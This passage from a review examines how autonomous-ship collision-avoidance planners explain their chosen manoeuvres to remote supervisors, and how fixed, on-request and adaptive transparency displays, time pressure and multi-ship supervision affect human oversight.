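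### From seven costs to one reason

Jose and colleagues used the planner from *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro. In its basic form, the planner simulates 13 courses, from 90 degrees to port of the planned course to 90 degrees to starboard, in steps of 15 degrees. It combines each course with four engine settings: normal speed, slow, stop and full reverse. This gives 52 tracks, including the original route at normal speed.

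Jose and colleagues turn the planner's scores into an explanation in five steps:

1. **Find the fact.** In situation S, each track τ has a total cost φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), the sum of the seven separate costs f. The planner chooses the track with the lowest total, τ\*.
2. **Find the foil.** The designer or supervisor picks a trait, such as "port turn", "reduced speed" or "closer to the original route". Among the tracks with that trait, the program takes the one with the lowest total cost as the foil, τ′. It also uses the original route as a second foil.
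3. **Find the advantages.** The program lists the costs on which the chosen track does better: F = {f : f(S, τ\*) < f(S, τ′)}.
4. **Pick the largest.** From F, it selects the cost with the greatest difference f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ\*).
5. **Put it into words.** It replaces the cost with something a navigator can interpret and inserts this into a ready-made sentence. Collision risk becomes a passing distance (CPA), a breach of the COLREGs becomes a rule number, and deviation from the route becomes a change of course or speed.

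Step 2 makes the comparison fairer because the program compares the chosen track with the best port turn available, not an obviously bad one. Unless two tracks tie, the program always finds at least one advantage in step 3, because a track with a lower total cost must have at least one lower individual cost.

Here is an invented example with three costs instead of seven. The ship is in a head-on encounter, the planner has chosen a starboard turn, and the trait is "port turn".

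| Track | Collision risk | Rule breach | Course deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starboard turn (chosen) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Port turn | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Advantage of the starboard turn | 1 | 6 | −2 | 5 |

The starboard turn is better than the port turn on both collision risk and rule compliance, with a larger advantage on rule compliance. The display would therefore explain that a port turn breaks Rule 14, which requires both ships to turn to starboard when they meet head-on.

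The reason depends on the foil, the alternative that the chosen manoeuvre is compared with. Suppose the foil is holding the original course, which scores 12 for collision risk and zero for the other two costs. The starboard turn then does better only on collision risk, so the display would compare the passing distances of the two manoeuvres instead.

The interface that Jose and colleagues built shows the supervisor all three tracks on a map. A table gives the course and speed for each, with the reasons directly below. The dots along the chosen and alternative tracks are further apart where the ship would go faster, which makes a change of speed easier to see than on a plain line.

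### What a single reason leaves out

The explanation in the example is true, but it omits the port turn's advantage of staying closer to the planned route. Jose and colleagues gave only one reason to avoid overloading the supervisor. Here the omission does little harm, because avoiding a small detour would hardly justify breaking a rule. However, an explanation that only ever supports the software's choice is of little use to someone looking for grounds to reject that choice.

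A single reason may also not be enough to explain the choice. To check this, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues add up the disadvantages of the chosen action and look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*). In the table, the disadvantages come to 2 and the rule breach alone counts for 6, so one reason is enough.

Now suppose that the starboard turn scores 1 for collision risk, 0 for the rules and 5 for course deviation, and the port turn scores 4, 2 and 1. The planner still chooses starboard because its total is lower, at 6 against 7. Starboard is better by 3 on collision risk and by 2 on the rules, but worse by 4 on course deviation. Jose and colleagues' method would give only the passing distance as the reason, but the advantage in collision risk does not outweigh the course deviation on its own, so a complete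 explanation needs both advantages.

Juozapaitis and colleagues would also display enough of the disadvantages to show why all the listed advantages are needed to outweigh them. In both examples, the course deviation would then reappear on the screen. They demonstrated the method on simple simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. They designed it for AI specialists, and it is unclear whether it would help a navigator.

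Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan's *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) uses explanations that routinely state both the gains and the losses of an alternative. On a ship, such an explanation might read: "A port turn would stay closer to the route, but it would breach Rule 14 and pass closer to the other ship." The researchers tested their explanations with 99 people recruited online, who judged a delivery robot's routes through a building. They told each person how much to value travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. In half of the scenarios, the robot's route was not the best by those values.

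All participants saw the robot's route and its expected results, and about half also received the explanations. The odds of judging a route correctly were about 3.8 times higher with explanations. By the study's fitted figures, a typical participant would recognise a poor route about 44 per cent of the time without explanations and 75 per cent with them.

This is more useful evidence than a satisfaction rating, because the participants had to reject bad plans and each question had a right answer. But Sukkerd and colleagues compared their explanations with no explanation, not with explanations that left out the losses, so the experiment doesn't show that stating the losses helped. The participants could also use a calculator, and they weren't dealing with an approaching ship.

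### The weights behind the words

The explanation also leaves out how much weight the planner gives each cost. In Johansen and colleagues' original design, a rule breach counts as 1 or 0, multiplied by a weight that the designers choose. In the table above, that weight is 6. If it were less than 1, the port turn would have the lower total and the planner would choose it. The supervisor sees "Breaches Rule 14" but never sees the weight, which affects how much the breach counts in the decision.

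Turning costs into familiar words can cause another problem. The original planner's collision cost depends on how fast the ships are approaching each other, how close they will come and how soon. The last two enter through a risk factor:

R = (1 / t) × (safe distance / d)⁴ if d is no more than the safe distance, and 0 otherwise

Here *d* is the predicted distance between the ships and *t* is the time until they reach it. The powers of 1 and 4 are typical values that a designer can change. Dividing by time makes the planner prioritise imminent dangers, which it can predict more accurately and has less time to deal with.

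Suppose the safe distance is 0.8 miles and the approach speed is the same on two tracks. One passes the other ship at 0.5 miles in 20 minutes, and the other at 0.55 miles in 10 minutes. Counting only the moment of closest approach, with time in minutes, the first has a risk factor of about 0.33 and the second about 0.45, so the planner would prefer the first on collision risk. But if the display expressed this advantage only as passing distances, the supervisor would read that the ship had chosen 0.5 miles over 0.55, which looks like a reason against the choice. The display could avoid this by also giving the times.

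Course deviation poses a similar problem because the original design generally penalises a turn to port more than an equal turn to starboard, to fit the COLREGs. An explanation that compared only the size of the turns could therefore give 15 degrees for both the chosen and the rejected manoeuvre, which would not explain the choice.

Designers could deal with these cases by checking each sentence against the calculation before displaying it. If the familiar measure contradicts the cost, the sentence needs more detail or a different measure.

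### When the software is wrong about the traffic

Even a perfect account of the planner's reasoning will contain any error in what the software perceived. If the software misses the small wooden fishing boat in the path of the starboard turn, the scores in the table stay the same, and the supervisor reads the same correct statement about Rule 14. If the software had detected the boat, the collision risk of that turn might have been 20 instead of 2. The turn's total would then have been 23, against 10 for the port turn, and the planner would not have chosen it.

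The comparison could even make the boat harder to notice, because it draws the supervisor's attention to the choice between port and starboard when the problem is that both calculations omit the boat. Jose and colleagues could not observe this effect, since their simulated planner had the exact position of every vessel.

The planner normally assumes that each vessel it has detected will continue in a straight line at a constant speed, but it can allow for some errors. Johansen and colleagues also had it consider small errors of one metre per second in speed and three degrees in direction. In one simulated crossing with several ships, this made the planner more cautious, and its own ship stopped to let the others pass. Allowing for these errors does not help with a boat the planner has not detected.

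Errors in an explanation can also lower people's confidence in the system. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) tested 232 people in simulated rides in a self-driving car. When the car's explanations contained errors, people rated its driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. More serious errors lowered the ratings further. On a ship, a wrong reason for a good turn could similarly lead a supervisor to take over unnecessarily.

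That would be a nuisance, but the supervisor would at least notice that something was wrong. The explanation in the fishing boat example gives no such warning. The National Academies report also cites research in which explanations encouraged people to rely too much on automation, even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. A correct but irrelevant remark about Rule 14 might well have this effect.

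### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tried their explanations on four experienced deck officers, all of whom held or had held management-level certificates. Each officer watched videos of four encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions. The first two encounters involved one other vessel each, and the rest involved two. The officers could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the planner's manoeuvre. Afterwards, they answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

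The officers generally gave favourable ratings on four of the questions: how useful the explanations were for supervision, how well they conveyed the system's reasoning, whether an alternative manoeuvre was useful, and how much the officers liked the explanations overall. They were less sure that the information was enough to accept or decline a manoeuvre. Their answers about reacting quickly suggested that the explanations added work, although one officer thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The study recorded only these opinions about speed and did not test how quickly the officers reacted.

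All four officers accepted the manoeuvre in the first two trials, and three accepted it in the fourth. In the third trial, where the ship met two others head-on, three declined. They wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a different manoeuvre that would break a COLREG rule. The officer who accepted said the comparison with an alternative had helped.

The third trial shows that a contrastive explanation can only compare the chosen manoeuvre with alternatives the planner can score. The planner compares courses and speeds, and calling the other ships first is not among its options. An officer who intends to agree an exception by radio already knows that the alternative breaks a rule, so pointing this out does not answer the officer's question.

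We cannot tell from the study whether the three officers were right to decline. The explanation may have helped them see what the planner had left out, or they might have declined anyway. To find out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group without explanations and an agreed answer for each trial. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that they need further work to show whether the explanations improve such decisions, so their conclusion that the study "demonstrated" an effective method goes too far.

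They also warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly because they were new. The sample is also very small. Even if four out of four randomly chosen officers liked a display, the true share among all officers could plausibly be as low as 40 per cent.

The officers' comments on the choice of foil are more useful, because a few experienced users can spot a design fault that the designers missed. The researchers picked the trait for each trial, but three of the four officers would have preferred to choose it themselves. One officer saw no need for slower speeds as alternatives, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they have to. The comments also included requests for alternatives with different CPA and TCPA values.

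One officer thought the comparisons would be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly, so a poor choice is harder to correct. The simulated vessel was an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots, so the study may have understated the comparisons' value. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest showing them on request.

### Sixty-six opinions of an AI assistant

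The survey by Jirak and colleagues in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* used a simpler kind of explanation. The assistant gives scores for rudder and speed but does not compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative. A high rudder score indicates that steering mattered, but not why the ship should turn to starboard rather than port. The survey therefore provides little evidence about contrastive explanations, though it does show how hard it is to measure what seafarers think of any explanation.

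The 66 respondents were cautious about trusting the assistant. They tended to disagree that it was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral about whether it was reliable and about other positive statements. This caution was sensible, because the researchers had prepared the assistant's outputs in advance. Respondents differed more over whether the explanations helped them understand its decisions. Some also doubted that it could handle a sequence of connected encounters, or jammed or falsified GPS signals.

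The people who finished the survey may not be typical. Of the 166 who opened it, only 66 are in the final sample, and most of those who dropped out did so within the first ten minutes. If sceptics were more likely to give up, the results overstate how favourably seafarers view such assistants.

The items on the explanation questionnaire also may not all measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic used to check this, was high for the trust questions in both encounters (above 0.9) but only 0.63 and 0.61 for the explanation questions. Further analysis suggested that the explanation questions measured three separate things, so an overall score could hide the difference between an explanation that is easy to read and one that is useful.

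Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn about relying on people's own ratings in this kind of research. The delivery robot experiment illustrates the problem, because participants were less likely to judge a route correctly when it did not fit the priorities they had been given, but were about as confident as before.

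A favourable rating can even be misleading, as one item in the Antwerp questionnaire shows. Respondents said whether they would override the assistant if they disagreed with it. Their answers tended in the opposite direction to those on most other items, so Jirak and colleagues reversed the item's scoring, which gave a lower score to respondents who said they would override the assistant. But a ship needs a supervisor who is willing to overrule the software when it has missed a fishing boat.

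## Should every layer be shown all the time?

The officers who tried contrastive explanations disagreed about when the explanations should appear, and a designer faces the same choice for every layer. A fixed display shows every layer all the time. A display on request starts with a few layers and lets the supervisor open the others. An adaptive display adds or removes layers by itself, depending on the traffic or on how busy the supervisor seems. Researchers have compared fixed displays with displays on request, though not on ships. Adaptive displays for ships are so far only a proposal.

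### Everything on the screen

A fixed display needs no trigger, and the supervisor never has to look for a hidden layer. But it adds clutter and the extra reading time found with the 34 navigators.

An Australian research group has repeatedly studied fixed displays using a task in which participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles should carry out a mission, and software recommends one. The low-transparency display shows how heavily the software weighs travel time, fuel use and the chance of discovery. The high-transparency display adds each vehicle's score on these three measures and the conditions, such as rain, that changed the scores. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments. With the high-transparency display, people made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and were better at telling good recommendations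 from bad, as measured by d′.

However, they improved only at accepting correct recommendations, not at rejecting wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the software.

The two newest experiments are discouraging for the ship display. The software gave wrong advice on a fifth of the missions, because it had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. When it left one out, the condition's symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph of the software's calculations. The students could catch the omission by comparing the two, much as a supervisor could notice that the software had missed a fishing boat by looking for a radar echo without a green circle. Yet the graph did not lead them to reject more bad advice. Green circles might work better, though nobody has tested this, because they sit directly on the radar picture, which navigators know far better than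 the students knew their task.

Fuller displays can also discourage checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the software's advice with a calculator if they accepted a financial penalty. Those with the more transparent display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved accuracy but also made people more dependent on the automation.

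One fixed display may not suit everyone. According to *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), more transparency improved accuracy only for people who were good at controlling their attention.

### Opening layers on request

*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of explaining software's proposals in a simulation with several vehicles. In the sequential version, participants had to step through the explanation in a fixed order, while in the demand-driven version they asked for information as they needed it. Participants trusted the software more with the demand-driven version, and performed as well or sometimes better. Tatasciore and colleagues report that participants using the demand-driven version asked for more detail on 68 per cent of trials and decided faster than those using the sequential version,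 with similar accuracy.

The faster decisions are not surprising, because the sequential version was bound to be slow. The experiment does not show whether asking for information works better than having it all on one screen, where people can skip whatever they don't need. On a ship, a sequential display would also have the advantage of taking supervisors through the plan, the analysis and then the detected vessels before they could approve a turn, so they would at least reach the layer that might reveal the fishing boat.

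Tatasciore and colleagues compared showing detail on request with fixed displays in two experiments, with 73 and 88 undergraduates. Each participant completed 50 missions with little detail, 50 with full detail and 50 in which they could choose to open the extra detail. Given the choice, participants opened it on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it appeared without delay. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never opened it and 12 opened it every time.

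Being able to ask for full detail did not make decisions more accurate than either fixed display did. This was not a strong test, because full detail did not clearly improve overall accuracy in these two experiments, so participants may have had little to gain by asking for it.

In the first experiment, participants tended to choose more detail for missions they thought were harder. They looked at each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10 before choosing a display. The missions for which they chose more detail had an average rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the others. The stakes made no significant difference. Participants chose more detail on 40 per cent of missions where a mistake would cost them more money and on 37 per cent of the rest.

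The encounter with the undetected fishing boat looks easy, so a supervisor who opens layers only when the traffic looks difficult would leave the acquisition layer closed. Supervisors have to suspect a problem before they ask about it, and they are less likely to suspect one if they disengage during long routine monitoring, as *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes.

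Operators can also be too busy to ask for a layer. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk et al., 2023) reviewed 14 studies of automation that can take on more or less of a task. When operators set the level of automation themselves, they could notice too late that they needed help, or be too busy to choose the right setting. The studies concern who does the work, not what a display shows, but a supervisor could easily fail to open a layer for the same reasons. The review mentions prompting operators when more help is available, but a boat that the system had not detected would not trigger a prompt.

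### Twelve seconds or twenty-five

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the software's choice of vehicle. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Higher transparency made them more accurate, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

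Both results can hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people with little detail judge 80 per cent of recommendations correctly in 25 seconds and 70 per cent in 12. With more detail, they judge 86 per cent correctly in 25 seconds and 76 per cent in 12. The extra detail adds six percentage points at both speeds, but hurrying still lowers accuracy by ten.

This result counts against removing all explanations from a display when time runs short, because some extra detail can help even in a hurried decision. But the students were reading only one table and three small graphs about a choice between two vehicles. A full set of ship layers contains much more, too much to take in within 12 seconds. People in a hurry may also rely more on the software, as *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports for people comparing photographs of faces.

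### A display that changes by itself

An adaptive display chooses which layers to show so that the supervisor doesn't have to ask for them. The 2023 review by Saghafian and colleagues lists four signals that automation should intervene: a critical event, a change in the operator's physiological measurements, worsening performance and a system malfunction. A ship's display could use the same signals to add or remove layers.

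Zhang and colleagues propose a more detailed framework for autonomous ships. It combines three kinds of input:

- **The ship's system:** its operating mode, confidence in the sensors, the COLREG rules applied, the CPA and TCPA, and the uncertainty in its results.
- **The surroundings:** traffic density, visibility, weather and the quality of the communication link.
- **The operator:** how quickly they respond, signs of workload, past interventions, and measures of trust and situation awareness.

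One component uses these inputs to estimate the operator's state. Another, the explanation manager, then selects an overview, the reasons for a decision, its uncertainty, alternative actions or an explanation for an emergency takeover. The selection can change because the inputs change as the operator acts and the encounter develops. The system also records what it displayed so that engineers and regulators can examine it later.

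The framework is a sensible list of what such a display would need, but Zhang and colleagues did not build or test it. Its most doubtful part is the estimate of the operator's state. A supervisor who has not touched the controls for two minutes may have stopped paying attention, and the display should then draw them back. But if they are studying a difficult encounter, the screen should stay as it is. Response times alone cannot distinguish the two.

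If the explanation manager takes its traffic inputs from the software's own detections, an undetected boat makes the traffic look lighter than it is. The display might then hide the acquisition layer because the encounter seems simple, even though only that layer could show the operator that the software missed a boat.

An adaptive display can also change at a bad moment. For example, the green circles might disappear because estimated workload has risen, just as a supervisor is comparing them with the echoes. If the estimate hovers around the threshold, layers could appear and disappear repeatedly. According to the 2023 review, frequent adjustments make operators feel disrupted and harm their performance. Designers could prevent the repeated switching by using two thresholds, for instance removing detail when estimated workload rises above 70 out of 100 and restoring it only when it falls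 below 50.

Even well-timed changes may make a display harder to learn. In their first experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues randomly mixed missions that showed little detail with missions that showed full detail, and they found no clear benefit from full detail. One possible explanation they give is that the switching may have kept participants from developing a consistent way to use the information. That possibility is a reason to keep each layer in the same place whenever it appears.

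*Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14 empirical papers and nevertheless found a shift in emphasis from fixed, high transparency towards transparency that adapts to people. This shift reflects what researchers recommend and does not show that adaptive transparency works. The evidence is stronger for adaptive automation, in which the machine takes over or returns parts of the work. *Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. These results may not carry over to transparency, because removing information does not take over any of a busy person's tasks and may leave them with less information to do the same work.

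### One ship with fifteen minutes to closest approach

How much the choice of display matters depends on how much time the supervisor has. The following times are assumptions. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reports, from research on automated cars, that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over. The other times are guesses.

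| What the supervisor does | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Recovers from another task and looks at the ship's situation | 27 seconds |
| Reads the planned manoeuvre | 10 seconds |
| Compares the radar echoes with the green circles | 15 seconds |
| Reads the analysis layer | 30 seconds |
| Reads the vessel classifications and sensor status | 20 seconds |
| Reads why the software preferred this manoeuvre | 20 seconds |
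| **Total** | **122 seconds** |

In the head-on encounter, the supervisor can wait about ten and a half minutes before ordering a 40-degree turn. Reading every layer would take about two minutes. Even if the guesses are wrong by a factor of two, there is time to read everything, so a fixed display with every layer seems reasonable here. Showing layers on request would also work, provided the detected vessels were visible from the start.

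One careful reading at the beginning would not be enough, because the radar might not pick up the fishing boat until several minutes later, after the supervisor had approved the plan. Repeating the 15-second comparison every three minutes would take up little of the watch, and the supervisor would need to reread the other layers only if something had changed.

The layers would be much less useful if the software first alerted the operator 60 seconds before the ship had to turn. After 27 seconds of recovery, the operator would have time to look at the plan and the circles, with about eight seconds left to act. An earlier alert would be a better remedy than a different screen layout, which can't make up for the lost time.

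### Two alerts at once

Supervisors may have to watch several ships. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification*, cites a 2010 suggestion that one operator can manage four or five uninhabited vehicles with plenty of automation. Zhang and colleagues describe a concept in which one person supervises up to six ships in quiet open waters, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. They doubt that current displays could support this, because operators already struggle to monitor a single uncrewed ship.

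A simple calculation for the six-ship concept supports their doubt. If an encounter lasts 15 minutes and is equally likely to begin at any time, it overlaps with the supervisor's ten-minute visit to that ship in only about 42 per cent of cases. The other 58 per cent of encounters would begin and end while the supervisor was looking at other ships, so the supervisor would depend entirely on alerts for them.

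Now suppose that two of the six ships raise alerts together. One must start to manoeuvre within two minutes and the other within five. Under the same assumed times, the supervisor could recover, read the more urgent ship's plan and check the circles in 52 seconds. After another 30 seconds to approve the plan or order a different turn, they could read every layer for the other ship and still have about a minute and a half left.

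The order is critical because a supervisor who began with the less urgent ship and read all its layers would take 122 seconds, and by then the other ship's deadline would have passed. Both alerts should therefore show how long the supervisor has left to act before they show any layer. The display could then open the plan and the circles for the more urgent ship and keep the other layers one click away. This is a limited form of adaptation, but it depends on a clear event rather than a guess about the supervisor's state of mind.

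The four ships without alerts could show a small status mark to confirm that they are following their plans. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) found that remote operators of an automated vehicle were more likely to intervene when there was no visual alert about its status. The researchers had instead expected operators to miss occasions when they needed to step in. A status mark could save a busy supervisor from unnecessary checks, although a ship that had failed to detect a fishing boat would show the same mark.

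If both ships had to manoeuvre within two minutes, the supervisor would just have time to read the plan and check the circles for each, which would take 104 seconds in all. With one minute for both, checking the first ship would take 52 seconds and leave eight for the second. Eight seconds is too short for even an experienced supervisor to judge a manoeuvre, although Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues cite research in which skilled operators managed emergencies better, even with several alarms sounding. The second ship's software would have to carry out its plan without waiting for approval, and the company would have to decide before the voyage whether it could accept that.
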